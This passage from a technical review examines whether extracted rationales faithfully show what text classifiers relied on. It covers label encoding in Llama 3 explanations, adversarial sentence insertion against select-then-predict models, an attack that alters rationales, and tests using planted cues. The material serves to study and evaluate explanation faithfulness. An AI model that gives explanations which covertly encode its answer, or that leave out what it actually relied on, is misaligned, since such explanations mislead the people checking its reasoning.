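Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations from Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either confirmed which adjective described which or told the reader to swap them. This sentence works like $c$, because it determines which adjective describes the film. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that explained its answer.

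When a review described a resplendent day and a hollow film, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence swapped the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". It chose the right adjective and omitted the second sentence in more than 70% of the reviews. If positive and negative adjectives are equally common, an adjective in a given position predicts the sentiment only 75% of the time (.5 × 1 + .5 × .5). On the five most common kinds of selection, the explanations scored −.497 under EVAL-X and encoded .114 nats, for a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

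Puli and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3 encoded despite an instruction to include "all the words that you looked at". But the prompt also asked for "as few words as possible", and leaving out the second sentence follows that instruction well. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking explanation can encode, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do so without conflicting instructions. The reviews were also built around a switch, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary reviews contain a switch.

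### Correlations created by the selection step

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) explains the same problem through the training data. The pairs of rationale $Z$ and label $Y$ come from $P(Y,Z \mid g)$, where $g$ is the extractor, but researchers who train a predictor on rationales treat them as samples from $P(Y,Z)$. Because the extractor selects the text, a full stop can predict the label in the rationales even if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews.

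The paper's experiment with an extractor that had no incentive to help prediction is less convincing than this argument. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the extracted fragments, while a new predictor trained on those fragments scored about 95% on them. The paper concludes that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the new predictor must have learned trivial patterns. But the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments, so its low score could reflect their unfamiliar form. The new predictor also did poorly on other reviews. If the extractor's choices had revealed the label, the predictor should have done well there too, because the same extractor picked those fragments. It seems more likely that the predictor memorised its training reviews.

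The paper's proposed remedy offers better evidence. During training, a second extractor, the attacker, searches each review for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label, and the predictor learns to output even odds on that text. Adding this to the standard joint system increased overlap with human highlights in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points.

On hotel reviews labelled for service, overlap with human highlights rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the original selections could be improved so much. Human highlights are an imperfect standard here because guests who praise the service may also praise the room, which makes comments about the room real evidence for the service label. All the text experiments also used a single random seed.

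FRESH lacks the feedback that can strengthen such patterns in joint systems, but its predictor still trains on $P(Y,Z \mid g)$.

Ellinson and colleagues' *Hide&Seek* (2026) keeps joint training but tries to stop the predictor from learning anything from a feature's absence. It replaces a proportion of each feature instead of removing some features completely. It also covers cases in which the switch affects the label directly. A word like "unfortunately" might be such a switch, since it directs attention to what follows and is itself a bad sign. Partial replacement would be awkward for FRESH, whose guarantee depends on keeping unselected words out of the predictor.

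### How much FRESH encodes

Attention scores give a specific reason to suspect encoding in FRESH. Puli and colleagues build a small attention model with three inputs, where the third decides which of the other two determines the label. As one parameter grows, the model's predictions approach the best possible ones. The third input affects where the attention goes, but the largest weight always falls on the first or second. A top-k rule that kept one input would therefore produce an encoding rationale, even though nobody had trained the model to hide anything.

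This model is built by hand, and a trained BERT may behave differently. FRESH averages the attention weights of twelve heads, and some of those heads may well give a word like "but" a high score. FRESH also usually keeps more than one word. A six-word rationale can fit both a switch and the word it points to, though nothing forces the extractor to include both. The three-word rationales on SST have the least room for both.

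None of these studies measured encoding in a trained FRESH pipeline on ordinary text. The MNIST result comes from joint training on images, the STRIPE-X experiments use simulations, composite images and template reviews, and the 2025 results come from joint systems. Together they show that a high score on rationales is compatible with heavy encoding, but not that encoding contributed to FRESH's score of .94 on Movies.

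A direct measurement would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train an evaluator on random selections of the same length as the FRESH rationales, joining the kept words as FRESH does. The FRESH predictor and the evaluator would then label the same FRESH rationales. Ideally, the difference between their log-likelihoods would be the predictor's gain from using the fact that the extractor chose these words. In the three-bit example, this difference is −.325 − (−.441), or about .116 nats.

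Some of the difference would arise because the predictor is trained on one kind of fragment, while the evaluator has to handle every kind. To estimate how much, the researcher could repeat the comparison with a selection rule that can't encode the label, such as always keeping the first six words. If the difference were just as large with that rule, the FRESH result would not be evidence of encoding.

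## Does the rationale show what the full-text model relied on?

Even when the choice of text doesn't encode the label, a rationale can contain ample evidence for that label and still omit the words that led a full-text model to it. Showing that the predictor and the full-text model are about equally accurate does little to rule this out.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and the full-text model gets 94% of 1,000 reviews right while the FRESH predictor gets 91%. They make 60 and 90 errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so if they share $s$ errors, the number of disagreements is

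$$d = 60 + 90 - 2s$$

If the predictor repeats all 60 of the full-text model's errors, the two models disagree on 30 reviews, or 3%. If they share no errors, they disagree on 150, or 15%. Independent errors would give about 14%. Real classifiers probably share more errors than independent ones would, because some reviews are hard for any classifier, but the two accuracies don't determine how many. For FRESH on Movies, the scores are .95 and .94. If these are accuracies on 200 test reviews, the two models could disagree on anywhere from 2 to 22 of them.

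Even two classifiers that always agree may do so for different reasons, since one might go by the studio's name and the other by praise for the acting. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) describes a similar problem with photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Earlier researchers had found that a model was accurate on the backgrounds alone and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, and it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Its accuracy on one part therefore did not show which part it used when given the whole photograph.

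### When several rationales would do

Texts often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. If a review has five favourable sentences and any one is enough for a positive label, each of the 31 possible selections of them is a sufficient rationale. A FRESH rationale containing only the second sentence would support an accurate prediction even if the full-text model had used only the fourth.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that finds such alternatives. It masks words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the model's output least. It then restores words in reverse order until the output passes a set threshold. The restored words are one sufficient subset. The search removes them and looks for another subset in the remaining text, stopping when that text no longer supports the decision. For one beer review, a recurrent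 network that predicted a good aroma rating had three sufficient subsets with no words in common.

One of their mathematical examples separates being sufficient from being used. Suppose the model's output is

$$f(x) = \max\{g_1(x_{S_1}), \ldots, g_L(x_{S_L})\}$$

where each $g$ depends on a different group of words and every one of them exceeds the threshold. The search returns all $L$ groups, although the output equals the value of the strongest group alone. The others would have produced the same decision only if the strongest had been missing.

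Deleting words can also mislead when evidence is redundant. If either of two words is enough, deleting one doesn't change the prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test removing words in order will therefore assign no importance to whichever of the two it removes first.

Different models can also rely on different words from the same redundant evidence. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network that performed about as well on the beer reviews as the recurrent one, but the words that sufficed for one network were typically not enough for the other. General praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", was often enough for the convolutional network, while the recurrent network relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma".

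An experiment on images is an extreme case of this. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved a trained network's confidence in its predicted class and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on these fragments, much as FRESH trains its predictor. The table gives accuracy in percent.

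| Network type | Full images | Original network on selected pixels | New network trained on selected pixels | New network trained on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people who tried to classify such fragments were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other networks trained on full images also did poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its training run, reached 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. New networks of all three types could still learn to classify the fragments when trained on them. A new classifier can therefore succeed on selected input even if an equally accurate full-input model cannot use that input.

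Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments are real statistical patterns in the photographs. This is uncertain, because they selected the pixels using the predicted class, and the arrangement of the pixels may encode that class. Individual words also carry more meaning than individual pixels, so the gap between models is probably smaller for text.

### The rationale depends on the attribution scores

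Only the attribution scores connect a FRESH rationale to the full-text support model. The predictor trains on the true labels, not on the support model's predictions. If the scores misrepresent what the support model used, the rationale will too, even if the predictor is accurate.

The connection is even weaker for any other full-text model. Li and colleagues trained models with the same architecture, data and training schedule but different random starting parameters, then compared the quarter of words that each ranked highest by scaled attention. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. The index ranged from .33 to .44 for ordinary models, which means that two models shared about 50% to 61% of their selected words. Random selections of this size would have an index of about .14. A company that scored words with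 one model and deployed another trained the same way would therefore show users many words outside the deployed model's top quarter.

FRESH's accuracy varies greatly with the scoring method, as the IMDB results showed. Some results from Chrysostomou and Aletras's out-of-domain study, for IMDB and for Amazon reviews of pantry goods, suggest that the method with the most accurate predictor is not always the most faithful to the full-text model. They measured faithfulness by giving rationales from each method to the fixed full-text model. They used the normalised versions of same-model sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for which higher is better, and averaged over rationales with 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

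| Dataset | Scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | FRESH macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random | .32 | .16 | not tested |
| IMDB | DeepLift | .36 | .25 | .872 |
| IMDB | Input-times-gradient | .36 | .23 | .598 |
| Amazon pantry | Random | .25 | .20 | not tested |
| Amazon pantry | DeepLift | .19 | .15 | .672 |
| Amazon pantry | Input-times-gradient | .28 | .25 | .486 |
| Amazon pantry | Scaled attention | .46 | .42 | .673 |

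On the pantry reviews, DeepLift chose words that mattered less to the full-text model than random words did. A FRESH predictor trained on DeepLift's words still did as well as one trained on the words from scaled attention, and far better than one trained on input-times-gradient's. On IMDB, DeepLift and input-times-gradient looked almost equally faithful, but their predictors were 27 points apart. (The averages cover several lengths, so the two methods may differ more at the 2% that FRESH kept.)

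Across the five scoring methods, Chrysostomou and Aletras found no clear correlation between these measures and FRESH's accuracy. The rank correlation with sufficiency was .97 on SST, but .16 on pantry reviews and −.11 on digital music. Each correlation uses only five points, so it must be close to .9 to be statistically significant. Sixteen of the eighteen correlations with sufficiency were positive, which suggests a loose link.

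Ranking scoring methods by FRESH accuracy therefore mostly measures how much a new classifier can learn about the label from the words each method keeps. A method that reliably picks words like "superb" and "awful" will do well even if the support model relied on something else. Such a ranking is a sensible way to choose a scoring method for a FRESH system that people will use, since they get the predictor's label, but a poor way to find out what the support model relied on.

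The 2023 Yelp result, in which FRESH beat an ordinary full-text model by 97.1 to 96.9, needs the same care. The predictor's words came from a different support model, which Li and colleagues had trained to resist small changes in its input and to align its attention with attribution scores. That model scored 96.1 on full reviews. Read as accuracies, 97.1 and 96.1 imply that the predictor and its support model gave different labels to at least 1% of the 38,000 test reviews, or 380, and possibly to as many as 6.8%. A predictor can score higher than its support model only by labeling some texts differently, so a larger margin is evidence of less agreement between them.

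On Yelp, the special training also raised the measured faithfulness of nearly all the scores, but it did not always raise predictor accuracy. For DeepLift, sufficiency rose from .29 to .82 and FRESH's score rose from 93.6 to 97.1. For plain attention, sufficiency rose from .31 to .59, but FRESH's score fell from 90.4 to 87.1.

### What happens when the kind of text changes

Chrysostomou and Aletras used two groups of three datasets. SST, IMDB and Yelp have two labels and 6,920, 20,000 and 476,000 training texts respectively. Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments have three labels and between 99,423 and 167,145 training texts each. They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on all three in the group without retraining, giving six in-domain tests and twelve out-of-domain ones. The table compares randomly chosen words with scaled attention, the best of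 the five scoring methods on both faithfulness measures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Sufficiency: random, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness: random, scaled attention | Macro F1: full text, FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | .38, .51 | .19, .39 | .901, .877 |
| SST | IMDB | .31, .53 | .23, .54 | .843, .818 |
| SST | Yelp | .32, .56 | .21, .48 | .879, .881 |
| IMDB | IMDB | .32, .55 | .16, .48 | .911, .879 |
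| IMDB | SST | .24, .35 | .27, .46 | .858, .809 |
| IMDB | Yelp | .35, .48 | .21, .45 | .910, .878 |
| Yelp | Yelp | .23, .32 | .12, .20 | .969, .940 |
| Yelp | SST | .41, .45 | .17, .24 | .868, .593 |
| Yelp | IMDB | .18, .34 | .19, .34 | .886, .780 |
| Music | Music | .34, .56 | .13, .32 | .706, .661 |
| Music | Instruments | .29, .54 | .19, .47 | .612, .580 |
| Music | Pantry | .33, .55 | .21, .46 | .646, .591 |
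| Pantry | Pantry | .25, .46 | .20, .42 | .702, .673 |
| Pantry | Music | .24, .47 | .19, .41 | .595, .577 |
| Pantry | Instruments | .17, .42 | .24, .52 | .645, .638 |
| Instruments | Instruments | .16, .34 | .26, .52 | .715, .698 |
| Instruments | Music | .21, .38 | .23, .46 | .613, .600 |
| Instruments | Pantry | .22, .39 | .27, .51 | .682, .645 |

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, but the scores often rose. For the model trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention went from .32 on Yelp to .45 on SST. This rise is misleading because the sufficiency of random words rose even more, from .23 to .41, so the advantage of scaled attention shrank from .09 to .04. They therefore recommend trusting a scoring method on new text only if it beats random words, and trusting it more the larger the margin.

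The margins over random words are smallest on both measures when the model was trained on Yelp and tested on SST, which is also where FRESH failed worst. But FRESH scored .940 on Yelp itself, where the margins were also small (.09 and .08), so a small margin does not always predict failure.

FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift was not significantly worse than the full-text model in five of the twelve out-of-domain tests. The jointly trained method of Bastings and colleagues was not significantly worse in nine, but it was compared with a weaker full-text model of its own kind. Chrysostomou and Aletras write that FRESH with one of those two scores was more accurate than the joint method in every case, but their figures include an exception. When both were trained on Yelp and tested on SST, the joint method scored .724 and FRESH with DeepLift scored .672.

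They also compared how two models ranked the words of the same text, one trained on that kind of text and the other on a different kind. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient gave similar rankings for both models and had the worst FRESH results. Scaled attention and DeepLift gave less similar rankings and better results. Their explanation is that low similarity reflects less attachment to spurious patterns. More simply, the two gradient methods may partly measure something the models share, such as their initial BERT parameters, and less of what each learned in training. If so, they would be poor guides to what either model relied on.

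The examples fit the idea that scaled attention depends on a model's own training. For the sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", models trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the one trained on Yelp gave most weight to "behavior", which seems more relevant to restaurants. A FRESH user who saw only "behavior" would learn something about the support model, but the predictor would have little information for classifying the sentence.

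### Inserting misleading text

Models that perform alike on ordinary tests can respond differently when text is inserted into a review. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues added one sentence to the beginning or end of each test input without changing the correct label. In a favourable beer review, the sentence might be "The tea looks horrible." They compared a full-text BERT with VIB and SPECTRA, two systems that select text first and then predict from it. Both use BERT for the extractor and the predictor but, unlike FRESH, train these components jointly. The table gives performance before and after the insertion. The figures are F1 scores for SQuAD, in which models find the answer to a question in a passage, and accuracies for the other datasets.

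| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 to 77.9 | 87.8 to 82.6 | 84.0 to 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 to 63.0 | 65.4 to 63.6 | 63.8 to 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 to 59.1 | 77.1 to 56.5 | 65.5 to 45.5 |
| Beer reviews (appearance) | 93.8 to 59.5 | 93.8 to 88.0 | 95.4 to 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews (cleanliness) | 99.5 to 79.3 | 94.0 to 59.3 | 94.5 to 51.3 |

On the beer reviews, the full-text model and VIB were both 93.8% accurate, but adding one sentence about tea made their accuracies differ by 28.5 points. Anyone who had used VIB's rationales to explain the full-text model would have missed how easily such a sentence could change that model's answer. The result shows that equally accurate models can behave differently, but not which words of the original reviews each model used.

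Chen and colleagues conclude that the select-first systems are generally more robust on four of the five tasks. Their scores did generally drop less, but after the insertion the full-text model was still the best of the three on SQuAD and ahead of SPECTRA on FEVER.

Robustness depended on whether the extractor kept the misleading sentence. When the added sentence in a hotel review described a car as "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. It did so half the time with "old" or "new", and in beer reviews it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. The sentence's position also mattered. VIB's score on SQuAD fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Training VIB on human rationales, or for SQuAD on the sentence containing the answer, made its drops larger on all three datasets with these annotations.

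FRESH may not resist the added sentence in the same way, because it selects words using a full-text support model. If that model responds strongly to "horrible" in the added sentence, faithful attribution scores should put the word in the rationale, which is then passed to the predictor. A FRESH system that was unaffected by the added sentence when its support model was misled would be more useful as a classifier but less faithful as an explanation of the support model.

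Inserting a short piece of text into the input can also change the rationale without changing the prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes a search for such text. The attacked systems often switched to selecting meaningless text or words that merely correlate with the label. Neither training on human rationales nor making the predictions more robust solved the problem. If the same label can come with very different rationales, a matching label is weak evidence that the rationale shows the reason for it.

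### Court cases and the judgement of lawyers

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested rationales on a full-text model and then asked a lawyer about them. The model, a version of BERT trained on legal text and adapted to long documents, predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and the model reached a macro F1 of .77.

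The study extracted rationales with the input-mask optimisation of Brinner and Zarrieß and with the flexible method of Chrysostomou and Aletras, which chooses the scoring method and rationale length for each text. It changed the flexible method to select several continuous passages of at least five tokens, since a legal decision rarely depends on a single passage. Both methods explain the fixed classifier, and the study did not train a FRESH predictor. The table also includes LIME, which scores words by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text.

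| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from the rationale alone | F1 without the rationale (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .25 | .45 | .51 | .54 |
| Attention | .26 | .42 | .73 | .44 |
| Scaled attention | .31 | .53 | .57 | .54 |
| LIME | .31 | .46 | .56 | .41 |
| Input-mask optimisation | .61 | .78 | .58 | .44 |
| Flexible method | .28 | .62 | .60 | .52 |

Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong. This is fair for input-mask optimisation, but the flexible method's sufficiency was barely better than random. The rationales also differed in length between methods, which affects both scores.

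There is reason to doubt even the rationales from input-mask optimisation. When the classifier saw only these rationales, its F1 fell from .77 to .58. F1 would not have changed if the classifier had given its original label every time, and since the two labels are equally common, it must have changed its answer in roughly a fifth of the cases or more. Rationales from plain attention gave a much higher F1, .73, even though their sufficiency score was close to that of random words.

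For the legal evaluation, one expert read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported that outcome. A second expert then judged each set of rationales without seeing the rest of the case. In nine of the ten cases, the flexible method's rationales neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. The same was true of input-mask optimisation in seven cases. Many of the selections were scraps such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. The first expert marked whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events. These passages totalled 3,959 tokens over the ten cases, fewer than the 5,183 that input-mask optimisation selected.

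The expert's verdict concerns plausibility and is compatible with two different explanations. The classifier may depend on dates and sentence fragments, in which case the rationales are accurate and the classifier is a bad one to use in court. Or the methods may have missed what the classifier depends on. The high comprehensiveness of input-mask optimisation gives some support to the first explanation, but that method searches for masks that score well on comprehensiveness. The sample is also very small, with ten cases and one assessor, though the gap between the lawyer's passages and the extracted ones is clear.

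### Evidence that a language model quotes

Large language models can quote evidence for their answers without a separate extractor. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote the parts that supported the label. Both models are much older than today's. Each prompt included four or six worked examples. They used 300 documents from each of five datasets and compared the quotations with evidence that people had marked.

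GPT-4's quotations often matched the human evidence more closely when its label was correct. On SciFact, where a model decides whether a scientific abstract supports a claim, their F1 was .76 when the label was right and .11 when it was wrong. For personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the figures were .85 and .15. On MultiRC the difference was much smaller, .71 against .59.

The labels probably explain part of the two large gaps. In SciFact and the Wikipedia data, one label means that there is nothing to find, so people marked no evidence for it. If a model wrongly reports an attack in a harmless comment, the text it quotes has no marked evidence to match. GPT-4's high recall (.92) and low precision (.18) for wrong labels on the Wikipedia comments fit this explanation.

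Elbakian and Carton also deleted the human-marked evidence and asked the models for the label again. GPT-4's accuracy was 6 to 24 points lower than with the whole document. This is evidence that the models partly use what people marked, although deleting an insult from a comment can also change the correct answer. The deletion test did not remove the model's own quotations, so it does not show whether the model relied on them. The study mainly measures agreement with human annotation, and Elbakian and Carton say that explanations produced by prompting are not faithful in the strict sense. They ask instead whether a wrong quotation is a sign of a wrong label, which is useful for a human checker to know.

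Their results are good evidence of redundancy in ordinary documents. They looked at cases where GPT-4 had quoted little of the human-marked evidence. In 51% to 76% of these, depending on the dataset, GPT-4 gave the right label both when they deleted that evidence and when they pointed it out. The exception was the Wikipedia comments, where it did so in 13% of cases. When GPT-4 was right both times, either the document offered other support or the model did not need any.

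### Tests that would measure reliance

The easiest test is to compare the predictor's label with the full-text model's label on every text. Agreement on the texts that the full-text model gets wrong is the most informative, since two good classifiers will agree on most easy texts even if they rely on different evidence. In the example with 60 and 90 errors, a predictor that repeated 50 of the full-text model's 60 mistakes would disagree with it on 50 reviews, while one that repeated only 10 would disagree on 130. Any two classifiers share some mistakes on hard texts, so the number of repeated mistakes needs a baseline, such as the number repeated by a second full-text model trained from a different random start.

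*The Explanation Game* reports such a measure, the communication success rate, which is how often the layperson's label matches the full-text classifier's. The layperson in the main experiments is a simple linear model that receives the selected words without their order. Treviso and Martins computed the rate for several scoring methods, including attention and gradients, so it is close to a test of FRESH-style rationales. But the rate covers all texts together, with no separate figure for those the classifier got wrong. Jain and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Li and colleagues compare FRESH predictors with full-text models by F1, which does not show how often the two agree.

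Even high agreement would not prove that the classifier and the layperson relied on the same words. The explainer receives the classifier's decision and could encode it in its choice of words, as in the disguised system of Zheng and colleagues. When Treviso and Martins trained the explainer and the layperson together, they tried to prevent this by banning very common words such as "the" from the message and usually hiding the decision from the explainer.

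Deleting the rationale from the full-text model's input tests reliance more directly. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of this deletion, and Chrysostomou and Aletras computed it for the same scoring methods that they used in FRESH. Plain attention, one of the two kinds of score in the original FRESH experiments, did only slightly better than random selection on SST and Yelp. On SST, deleting its words scored .22, against .19 for random words and .39 for scaled attention. On Yelp the figures were .14, .12 and .20. Plain attention did better on IMDB, at .31 against .16 for random words. A FRESH rationale from scaled attention therefore tends to contain words that mattered to the support model, while one from plain attention may contain few more of them than a random selection would. All of these figures can miss some reliance when the text is redundant, and the model's response to unfamiliar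 fragments can distort them.

The third test uses a model known in advance to rely on a particular cue. Zhou and colleagues create one by changing the training data. With two labels, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy from the original content alone to $\max(r, 1-r)$. Then they add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on the positive images. With $r = .5$, the original content doesn't help predict the new label, so a model that is 95% accurate must be using the cue, and a good explanation should point to it.

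In their image experiments, they trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart under these conditions, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently placed nearly all of its scores inside the altered area. SHAP did best, placing 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from scores spread at random. They also tested attention and rationale models on text and report failures there too.

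A researcher could test FRESH by randomising the labels of film reviews, then inserting "Tuesday" into the positive ones and "Thursday" into the negative ones. Marking both labels helps because a model can use the absence of a cue, which no rationale can highlight. A model could still learn "Tuesday" alone and treat every other review as negative, so Zhou and colleagues count every place where a cue might have appeared. The FRESH studies by Jain and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Li and colleagues used ordinary datasets without planted cues.

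Randomised labels would make the test too easy in one respect, because accuracy alone would reveal that a rationale had omitted the weekday. The predictor would have no other clue to the label, so its accuracy would fall to chance. The test is harder for FRESH if the reviews keep their true labels and the weekday is an extra clue. A predictor could then do well using "acting is superb" while the full-text model relied on "Tuesday". To detect this, the researcher would remove the weekday from each review, note where the full-text model's predicted label changed, and count how many of the rationales for those reviews had included the weekday.
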